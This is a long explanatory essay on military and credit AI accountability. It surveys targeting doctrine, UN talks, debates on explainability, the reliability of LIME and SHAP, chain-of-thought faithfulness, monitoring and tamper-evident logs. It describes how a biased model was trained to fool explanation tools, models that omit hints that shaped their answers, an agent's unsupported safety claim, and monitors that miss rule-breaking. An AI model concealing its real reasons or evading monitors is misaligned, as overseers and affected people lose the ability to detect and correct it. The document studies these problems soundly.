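In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the new version, which the Pentagon did not publish. The document says that a person now initiates actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

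The same doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for compliance with the law of war. These passages are hard to reconcile with the vision of AI that acts first. A person monitoring the AI can be answerable for a strike only if she could have stopped it, and she must have a reason to stop it while the missile can still be stopped. In that time, a short live warning that the video is 11 days old would help her more than the complete file.

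Better records might also help the software catch mistakes. The Straits Times reports that several targeting experts hoped connected systems could check a target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might have helped at Minab, and its result would be useful to include in any strike record.

Two months later, on 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table applies the four definitions to the warehouse.

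| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | What it would cover in the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How often the detector is right in conditions like those of its tests |
| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Whether it still works in dust, or when the enemy uses decoys |
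| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Whether engineers can make it stop treating every guarded building as a rocket store |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Whether staff notice a run of bad nominations and can shut it off |

The memorandum doesn't mention explainability or traceability. Controllability comes closest, because staff need some record of outcomes to monitor them. But a detector could pass all four tests even if an investigator couldn't tell why it flagged a particular warehouse.

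NSPM-11's section on accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. A commander's responsibility for an unlawful strike comes from older law and the Pentagon's own rules. The memorandum leaves that responsibility in place but adds nothing that would make it easier to establish.

In a memorandum, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) was concerned about any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment.

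The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and no public version seems to have appeared by late November. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have approved a text without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new version comes out, the 2023 wording is the latest available to the public. The memorandum requires the update to be consistent with its four terms, but it does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove the words "auditable" and "explainable".

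### British policy

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out five principles for military AI in 2022 and turned them into a directive, JSP 936, in November 2024. One principle requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so.

JSP 936 covers AI across defence, so it applies to a British decision-support system whether or not anyone classes the software as a weapon. The principle also mentions outputs, so it comes closer than the American directive to addressing why this warehouse was on the list. Its main weakness is the word "appropriately", because a commander in a hurry and a lawyer reviewing the strike later will have different ideas of how much understanding was appropriate. Like the Pentagon, the ministry also decides for itself who the relevant people are, and they are unlikely to include bereaved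 relatives.

### The words that left the UN text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) tried to agree on the elements of a new instrument. The group's drafts, such as its *Rolling text* (2025), deal with weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, so decision-support systems that leave the choice to a person are outside their main subject.

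Paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft report required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. ICRC lawyers linked it to paragraph 32, which prohibited using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A commander can't limit effects that he can't predict, so the ICRC saw the two paragraphs together as a practical form of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. It urged governments to keep both.

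The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, without the four words. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), some states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version also dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. It kept a description of lethal autonomous weapons, restrictions on systems that can't comply with humanitarian law, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgment.

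The text also dropped a more specific safeguard, although governments still agree that human judgment is necessary. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, describes the removal of a requirement that a person verify a target selected by AI before the strike.

Existing law never tells commanders to keep a record, so a government can't defend deleting traceability on the ground that it changes nothing. That defense is fair for predictability, because a weapon with unpredictable effects is already unlawful in most uses, and to a lesser extent for reliability. Paragraph 39(c) could have stated what advocates of strike records otherwise have to infer. Even then it might not have bound anyone, since Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a United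 Nations transcript.

In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. When the treaty's members met in Geneva in November, most wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

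Early on 21 November, the experts received a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Supporters of traceability can propose it again during those two years, but the group works by consensus, so any government that wanted the word removed in September can block its return.

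## The case for tested reliability over explanation, and the case for interpretable models

Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, technology should be more explainable where an unintended attack would do more harm. Some critics would put the effort spent on explanation into testing instead, because a good explanation does little for people harmed by a wrong decision. Others would use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact.

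### London's argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that people shouldn't demand more explanation from medical AI than they get from medicine. His examples were aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium, which they have used to steady patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it works.

London accepts that explanations are valuable where the theory behind them is nearly complete. Engineers can explain why an arch will carry a load because they understand loads. Medical theories are less dependable. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system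 because doctors can follow it, the system will miss illnesses that a more accurate one would have caught.

The usual counterexample is a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a doctor had used the score to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. London replies that the network correctly predicted deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. He wants regulators to approve each system for a specific task after trials against current practice, as they approve a drug for specific conditions.

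This is a good rule, but someone has to notice that the questions differ. In the pneumonia case, researchers noticed because they could read the asthma rule in a model trained on similar data. A trial might have revealed the problem only after patients had died.

Some supporters of tested reliability require more than accuracy. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a version from Durán and Jongsma in which experts must also have grounds to think the inputs are relevant to the question. Software that claims to detect criminals from their faces would fail this requirement even if it scored well on a set of photographs.

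### Which decisions need reasons

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Scott Robbins (2019) objects to the general principle that AI must be explainable. He thinks the need for reasons depends on the decision, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes it. When software locks a bank card after an odd purchase, the customer can confirm the purchase and carry on, so nobody needs to know which pattern triggered the lock. Robbins also describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He would judge it by those results, though he acknowledges a worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

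Robbins disagrees with London about loans. He thinks a refusal needs a reason because it can change the course of someone's life, and that lenders therefore shouldn't use machine learning to decide who gets a loan. An explanation helps a lender's employee reject a bad ground, such as the applicant's race, only if she already knows which grounds are acceptable. If she does know, Robbins argues, a programmer can write those grounds into ordinary rules, and the lender doesn't need machine learning.

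This overlooks that lenders use machine learning to work out how much each factor should count. A lender may know that debt and payment history are acceptable grounds for a decision without knowing how many points each deserves, or at what level additional debt starts to matter. It can restrict a model to approved factors, use past loans to set the points for each, and print the result as a scorecard.

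### The refused applicants missing from the tests

London's approach seems to suit lending for applicants who get loans, because a bank makes thousands of similar decisions and finds out within a few years who repaid. The bank's validators don't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender accepts 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 280 of those borrowers default. The table compares two possibilities for the other 3,000.

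| Outcome | If 10% of refused applicants would have defaulted | If 30% would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and repaid | 6,720 | 6,720 |
| Accepted and defaulted | 280 | 280 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 300 | 900 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 2,700 | 2,100 |
| Share of decisions that were right | 70.2% | 76.2% |

The lender's records would be identical in both cases. It could truthfully report a 4% default rate in either, although in one it turned away 600 more people who would have repaid.

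Statisticians often estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid by assuming that they would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar details, a method called reject inference. It works badly if employees refused people because of something that isn't in the data, such as a doubtful document. A lender can also check whether the people it refused repaid a loan from another lender, but this covers only those who got one, perhaps on worse terms.

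Retraining can make the problem worse. If a model rejects almost everyone with a short credit history, the next version will have hardly any such borrowers to learn from. Under London's rule, the lender has tested its model only on the kind of people it accepts but uses it on every applicant.

### Testing and judgment in war

An army that wants to rely on testing needs many comparable cases. Suppose the warehouse detector is wrong once in 100 times. The chance that it would pass 299 independent tests without an error is

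0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 correct results in a row. An army could stage 300 tests on a desert range, but they would reveal little about the detector's accuracy in a crowded city. The old results also no longer apply if the enemy learns that the detector looks for military trucks beside a building and switches to delivering the rockets in bakery vans.

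The army may not learn much from its strikes either. A photograph can show that a missile hit the warehouse but often can't show whether rockets were inside, and nobody routinely searches the buildings that the detector passed over. Outsiders know even less. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that Clearview AI offered Ukraine facial recognition although the system's overall reliability is unclear.

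Wood and colleagues also warn that an objection to one military system may not apply to another. A system that intercepts incoming missiles is easier to test than one that detects stored rockets, because its owners can fire dummy missiles at it and count how many it shoots down.

Nathan Wood, a philosopher of military ethics, doubts that explanations can make up for missing test results. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), he argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair a system. They are much less useful to the soldiers who deploy it, and may even lead those soldiers to think mistakes are unlikely. He compares a skilled operator to an animal handler, who can't describe what happens in a dog's brain but learns to tell from small signs what the dog is about to do. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) develops the same comparison and concludes that explanations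 help somewhat, but that sensitive uses need "a thick and reliable form of trust".

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, recommend that commanders avoid deploying opaque systems by default. A commander should consider one if she expects that she would otherwise exhaust her capacity for sound judgment and that neither simpler systems nor other officers could relieve her. For example, she may be coping with the present threats but expect to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front. She could then let an opaque system handle incoming missiles and drones while she makes the other decisions.

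The default is the best part of this advice, because a commander can follow it without any intuition about the machine. The comparison with dog handlers is weaker, because a handler may work with the same dog for years, while developers may retrain a system within weeks, as Wood and Rebera note. A commander also can't develop good instincts about a detector if she seldom finds out whether it was right. And the advice relies on an exhausted person noticing that her judgment is failing. Wood and Rebera would have her superiors take the decision away from her if necessary, but in a crisis they may be as tired as she is.

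### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but she doesn't think testing makes an opaque model acceptable. In her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that if a simple explanation matched an opaque model in every case, people could use the explanation in place of the model, and that otherwise the explanation is sometimes wrong.

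Suppose a lender uses an opaque model to refuse 50,000 people, and a simple model built to explain it reproduces 90% of those refusals. The simple model predicts approval for the other 5,000, so it can't supply a true reason for refusing them.

Rudin expects that a readable model will often be just as accurate, because many models may fit the same data almost equally well, and when they do, at least one is likely to be simple. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

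Her main proposal is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. London's charge of prejudice largely doesn't apply to this proposal, because it doesn't require anyone to accept worse predictions. She and London disagree in practice only when the interpretable model is less accurate.

### What a readable credit model costs

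In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition with about 10,000 anonymised records of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Teams had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. FICO asked them to build an opaque model and explain it, but Rudin's team built a readable one. It combined several small models, each covering one group of factors, such as late payments.

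In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin and Joanna Radin report that the team found methods ranging from deep neural networks to classical statistics differed in accuracy by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error. FICO gave the team a special award for its transparent model.

The result is encouraging, but a competition of this size can't rule out a small loss. Suppose a team tests its model on 2,000 people and gets 73% of the predictions right. The standard error is

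√(0.73 × 0.27 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01

or one percentage point. Testing two models on the same people gives a somewhat sharper comparison, but a real gap of half a point could still go unnoticed. A lender with a million applications would make 5,000 more wrong predictions because of it.

The FICO data also suited simple models, since they came as 23 ready-made summaries of each person's credit record. An opaque model might gain more from raw bank transactions. The repayment results covered only people who had opened an account, so the competition couldn't show which model would better predict repayment by people whom lenders refuse.

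Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of data in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, comparing seven types of readable model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. The readable models worked much like scorecards, except that each factor had a curve instead of a short list of points. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data arranged in tables. Buijsman cites several earlier comparisons that also found no clear trade-off.

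These findings don't show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using an interpretable model. The lender can find out by training both interpretable and opaque models on its own records, which costs little compared with building a lending business. Rudin suggests a milder rule under which a company that introduces an opaque model must also report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A regulator could then see whether the lender's opaque model was any more accurate.

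People can still draw the wrong conclusions from a readable model. Suppose a scorecard deducts points for recent credit applications. An applicant who waits six months will score better, but she may be no more able to afford the loan. London warns that people who can see such a pattern may mistake it for a cause. A scorecard with 400 factors would also be hard to follow, even if each line were simple.

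### Where no readable model will do

A scorecard works because each input, such as income or missed payments, means something by itself. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and none of them means "truck" by itself. Those numbers also change if the truck moves a metre to the left. A scorecard that assigned points to each number would therefore be useless.

Rudin and her colleagues have tried to make image models easier to interpret. One of their systems identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and a person can see which parts it matched, such as two similar beaks. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But a neural network still computes the similarity, and a person can't follow that calculation the way they could follow a scorecard.

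The gap is wider for language and general-purpose models. A points table can't summarise a file of intelligence reports or answer questions about any product a shopper names. Buijsman sees some promise in research that isolates the parts of a language model responsible for particular behaviour. Researchers can alter what the model writes by changing those parts, but they can't always predict the other effects.

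An opaque model can still have a limited role. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee decides all the others without AI assistance, so every rejected customer can get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. A lender could similarly let an opaque model approve some loans and have employees decide the rest. It would have to hide the scores from the employees, who might still guess that the applications they received had scored too low for automatic approval.

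In the warehouse case, the detector could determine only where to send a drone, and officers could use the new video to decide whether to attack. The record would then show why they attacked, but not why the drone went to that building rather than another. If the new video were unclear, the officers might still rely on the detector.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 9,000 out of a million applicants, and a readable one wrongly refuses 10,000. London's reasoning favours the opaque model because it wrongly refuses 1,000 fewer people. But if the readable model's reasons enable more than 1,000 of the people it wrongly refused to get the decision corrected, and nobody can correct the opaque model's mistakes, fewer people end up wrongly refused under the readable model. Buijsman makes the general point that the quality of the final decisions depends on whether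 people can correct a system's mistakes, as well as on its accuracy.

This still treats a reason as a means to better results. Other philosophers whom Buijsman discusses think a person can be owed a reason even if it doesn't improve results. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to plan around the rules that govern one's life and to object when others apply them badly. On her view, a bank that refuses a loan without giving a reason may wrong the applicant, even if the applicant would certainly have defaulted.

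London also wants to protect people from arbitrary power, but by limiting each system to tasks that testing has shown it does well. That would help the applicant if the bank used an untested model, but it wouldn't tell her what to change before she applied again. An interpretable model could, although Rudin's case for such models rests more on catching errors than on a right to reasons.

American credit law is consistent with Vredenburgh's view, since a lender must give reasons for a correct refusal as well as a mistaken one. But higher stakes don't always create a stronger right to a reason. An enemy soldier whom a detector correctly identifies may be killed, and no army owes him an explanation before it fires. A refused borrower loses much less, but she still has to live under the bank's rules, and knowing them lets her change her plans.

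## Does the record state the real reasons?

A refused borrower can plan around a lender's rules only if the reasons it gives her are the ones that decided her case. Even an honest lender can find it hard to identify those reasons. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a bankruptcy or an unpaid tax bill, and an applicant has both. The model still refuses her if the lender deletes the bankruptcy from her file, which suggests that the bankruptcy didn't matter. But it also refuses her if the lender deletes only the tax bill, which suggests that the bankruptcy was enough by itself.

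Researchers use two tests of a stated reason. Comprehensiveness measures whether the result changes without the reason, and sufficiency measures whether the reason produces the result by itself. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that one must specify what an explanation claims before judging whether it is faithful. For example, it can be true that an applicant's bankruptcy was enough for a refusal but false that the applicant would have passed without it.

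### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, change a model's inputs and measure how the output moves. LIME, which dates from 2016, starts with one applicant and makes many altered copies of her file. The opaque model scores each copy, and LIME looks for a simple formula that gives similar scores. In outline, it minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is one of the copies, f(z) is the opaque model's score for it, and g(z) is the simple formula's score. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that closely resemble the applicant. The simple formula multiplies each of a few factors by a number and adds the results, and LIME reports those numbers as the explanation. Because LIME generates the copies at random, a second run can give different numbers.

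SHAP, introduced in 2017, estimates the Shapley shares calculated earlier for card utilisation and credit history. To measure what a factor contributes, it needs the model's score without that factor. Most models can't leave a factor out, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants. TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree-based models, while KernelSHAP works on any model by sampling combinations of factors.

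LIME and SHAP can both help developers find mistakes. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its developers could easily have missed this without such a method. But LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP test the model on made-up people, sometimes including people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

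In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used this weakness to hide a biased model. They trained it to tell real records from artificial ones. For real defendants in a Florida dataset, it predicted reoffending from race alone. For artificial records it used a harmless factor instead. LIME and SHAP tested the model mostly on artificial records, so they often reported the harmless factor as the main reason, although the trick worked less well on SHAP. The trick requires a dishonest developer, and an auditor could expose this model by comparing its predictions for real people of different races. But a lender that wanted to hide discrimination could give a regulator explanations that show no sign of it.

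In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction, which is a problem even for honest users. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the result as median rank correlations below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods put the factors in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. It also objects that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. The objection is fair, but a refused applicant receives only one list of factors and isn't told which quantity the lender calculated.

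### Tests on credit models

Recent tests on credit data show how the stated reasons can change with the explanation method while the applicant's file stays the same. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a combination of five models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They then applied two explanation methods, SHAP to 100 test applicants and LIME to 50, and ranked the factors by average importance. The two methods shared eight of their top ten factors but only one of their top three. LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are based on averages, so they don't show how often a particular applicant would get a different notice.

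Running the same explanation method twice can also give different reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example from German lending data in which a model confidently predicted a bad outcome for an applicant. Two runs of the same SHAP software listed three completely different factors as the most important. This may be an extreme case, and a lender can reduce the variation by taking more samples.

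*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) reports average robustness scores of 9% for SHAP and 23% for LIME on a neural network trained on home-equity credit data, where anything under 50% counts as highly unstable. DeepLIFT, which works back through the network's layers, scored 84%. Its explanations were more stable, but they may not give the real reasons for a decision, since software that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly stable even when the real reason was something else.

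*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) reports the most reassuring result. Lin and Wang trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. SHAP ranked the credit limit first in 96 models and second in the other four. One factor in the middle of the list ranged from 15th to 61st, but a notice with four reasons would rarely include it. Fourth place was less stable. The amount that customers had paid in September ranked third in 29 models, fourth in 49 and between fifth and seventh in the other 22. These rankings cover all customers together, and one person's reasons could vary more.

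Larger differences appear between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP explanations of pairs of models that made the same prediction, using 24 datasets, some of them outside lending. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5, and explanations differed most between models of different types.

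This isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP, because two loan officers can also refuse the same person for different reasons. But it does strengthen Rudin's objection to explaining an opaque model with a simpler one. The simpler model could reproduce every refusal and still use different factors.

The choice of comparison group may matter more than any of this. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and examined 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant first with a broad group of people who had only just passed, then with the people in that group whose files were most similar. Switching to the narrower group changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Because the data were simulated, they could also replace the lender's model with the true risk formula, which changed the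 leading reason for only about 7%.

The table shows one of their applicants, who was using 53% of her card limit and had an account more than 90 days overdue. The contributions are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of default, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| | Broad group that just passed | Most similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of card limit in use | 53% | 27% |
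| Share with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Her late payments explain the whole gap between her and the broad group. But the similar applicants had all paid late too and had still passed, so her card borrowing stands out when she is compared with them. Neither calculation contains an error. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in explanation was unusually large.

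Some lenders may want a language model to turn such figures into sentences, which can introduce more mistakes. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a model that was small by 2026 standards. In the one case they published, the applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%, mainly because of the size of the loan. The language model's written rationale omitted the loan size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and business purpose, although the figures showed that all three lowered it.

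One case doesn't show how often this happens, and a larger model might do better. But the rationale read smoothly, so a busy loan officer would probably have accepted it. Pratama and Tseng recommend an automatic check that each factor in the text appears in the figures and points in the same direction. If the text fails this check, the lender should use a fixed template.

### What disagreement means for a notice

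American law requires the principal reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it scored. If the reasons change when the lender reruns the same software on the same file and model, the change comes from the software's sampling, not from the decision. The lender must take more samples until the list stops changing, or use another method, before it can honestly call the reasons principal.

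If the reasons change with the comparison group, both lists may be accurate, and the CFPB's commentary leaves the lender a choice. A lender may look at both lists and send the less embarrassing one, so it should fix the method and the comparison group before it sees any results, and save a record of them with the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing the applicant with people close to the pass mark, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused her instead of approving her.

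They also show how a correctly calculated list can leave out the most useful reason. Their example uses a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which later sought a patent for it. The procedure ranks factors by their Shapley shares. Suppose a short credit history and high card utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving history and utilisation 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries.

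If the applicant needs a reduction of 3.5 to get the loan, correcting her utilisation would be enough, but correcting either listed factor alone would not. If the utilisation figure is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. The applicant with a bankruptcy and an unpaid tax bill would get no reasons, because removing either one alone wouldn't change the decision. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule, and there may not be one. A lender could at least test for strong combinations like this one and report the factors together.

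The EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case that an explanation could state what would have changed the result. Such a statement is easier to check. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have passed with card balances below $2,000, anyone with access to the model can enter a lower balance and see whether she passes. The lender still chooses which change to mention when several would have worked, but it can't easily give a false one.

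Even a notice that describes the model perfectly can mislead. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a previous default ranked 16th out of 17 factors, apparently because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. A notice based on that ranking would list the grade and omit the default. An applicant whose file wrongly includes someone else's default could dispute it with a credit agency, but she can't dispute the lender's grade there. A lender that feeds one score into another should trace its reasons back to facts that the applicant can recognise.

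An interpretable model removes doubt about how a result was calculated, but the lender still has to choose a comparison group and trace any inputs that are themselves scores.

### The hint test

A credit model has fixed factors that a lender can change one at a time, but a language model's chain of thought is free text, and nobody has a complete list of what might have influenced the answer. Researchers therefore add an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. Among the cases where the answer changes to C, they count how many chains of thought mention the hint.

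Suppose 200 answers out of 1,000 change to the hinted option, and 78 of those 200 have chains of thought that mention the hint. The faithfulness rate is 78/200, or 39%. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because language models don't always answer the same way twice. If 20 answers changed to each of the other wrong options, about 20 of the changes to the hinted option were probably chance as well. The corrected rate is 78/180, or 43%.

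Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of the test in 2023. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic ran the hint test on newer models in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint 25% of the time when it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Both were trained to write out long chains of thought before answering, which does seem to make their records somewhat more complete. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), models with this training mentioned cues significantly more often than models without it.

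*Lie to Me* (2026) later reported a much higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers that the hint had influenced, compared with 39% in the earlier test. The paper suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the company may have updated the model, and that its automatic judge accepted looser acknowledgements. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and neither figure is a general measure of honesty. Even in the later test, about a quarter of the reasoning chains failed to acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer.

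None of these figures covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better or worse. The test results are also easier to interpret than real decisions, because the researchers know what they planted. If a language model refuses a loan, the lender doesn't know whether to check for the influence of the applicant's postcode, the order of the documents or a phrase in her bank statement.

People fail similar tests. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. A loan officer or a colonel may be just as wrong about why they made a decision. Courts deal with this by questioning witnesses and comparing their answers with documents. A language model that is asked the same question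 again mostly produces more text of the same kind, as ChatGPT did when Which? asked it about the soundbar.

### Good enough for monitoring

Some researchers think the hint test sets the wrong standard for safety work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in a 2025 post that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. A model can use a hint that the answer is C without working through any steps, so it has little need to write the hint down. But it may be unable to finish a task with many difficult steps unless it writes some of them out.

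A record is faithful if it shows what produced a particular output. To be monitorable, it only needs to contain enough signs of trouble for a reader or another program to notice. The shopping agent's unsupported claim of "strong safety results" was a poor explanation of its choice but a useful warning to the investigator.

Monitoring can also work with records that often fail. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in ten separate tasks, and a monitor that reads its reasoning has a 40% chance of noticing each time. If the chances are independent, the probability that the monitor misses all ten is

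0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

The developer will almost certainly learn that the agent has a problem. But for each borrower among the ten, there is a 60% chance that her record shows nothing wrong. The calculation fails if the monitor misses all ten cases for the same reason, such as the agent never needing to write down how it broke the rule.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor. A developer therefore has to retest its monitors on each new model, and a regulator shouldn't write a rule that assumes the reasoning will stay readable.

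### Logs that outsiders can check

A log of actions is easier to check than an explanation or a chain of thought, because other people often have their own records of the same event, while nobody outside the model has an independent record of its reasons. If an agent logs that it ordered seat A at 14:05, the retailer should have a record of the order and the bank a record of the payment. If a lender's log shows a request for a credit report, the credit agency should have a record of that request. A log entry for a missile launch should match the damage on the ground.

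Some events leave no trace outside the log, so its owner could later alter those entries without contradicting anyone. A hash chain like the Flight Recorder's makes such changes visible. For example, the lender that refused the freelance designer might log her monthly income, her score and the code for the reason it gave her. A simplified chain could start from zero and compute each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the new entry and taking the remainder after division by 97.

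| Entry | Number logged | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if the income becomes 5,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income in dollars | 2,600 | 78 | 59 |
| Score | 118 | 82 | 46 |
| Reason code | 12 | 4 | 43 |

Suppose the lender later realises that its agent missed half her earnings and changes the income to 5,200 to hide the mistake. Every later fingerprint changes too, and the last one goes from 4 to 43. If the lender sent the original last fingerprint to an outside body on the day of the refusal, the two won't match. If it kept all the fingerprints to itself, it could recalculate them and nobody would know.

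This toy version is easy to cheat because an income of 2,697 also gives 78. Real hash functions have so many possible fingerprints that, in practice, nobody can find a second entry with the same one.

The chain proves that the lender hasn't changed these entries since it sent the last fingerprint away. It doesn't prove that the designer earned $2,600, a figure that was wrong from the start, or that the lender refused her because of low income.

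Chang and Chang would forbid an agent to save a memory or carry out a plan until it has written a record of its claim, the evidence and what is missing. This would prevent the agent from inventing a reason afterward, but the agent could still record one reason beforehand and act for another.

To find out whether income decided the case, the lender has to change the income and run the system again. If the system is a language model, the lender has to run the application many times with each income figure and compare how often the model rejects it. The lender can use a saved chain of thought to choose which facts to change, but not as a substitute for the tests.

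### Which records can carry legal weight

In consumer software, the log of the agent's actions should carry the most weight. It can settle whether the agent ordered the wrong seat or cancelled the wrong ticket, and the retailer or airline can confirm it. A chatbot's stated reason for a recommendation is poor evidence of why it made that recommendation, but it is good evidence of what the company's product told the customer, which may be all she needs if she complains that a safety claim misled her.

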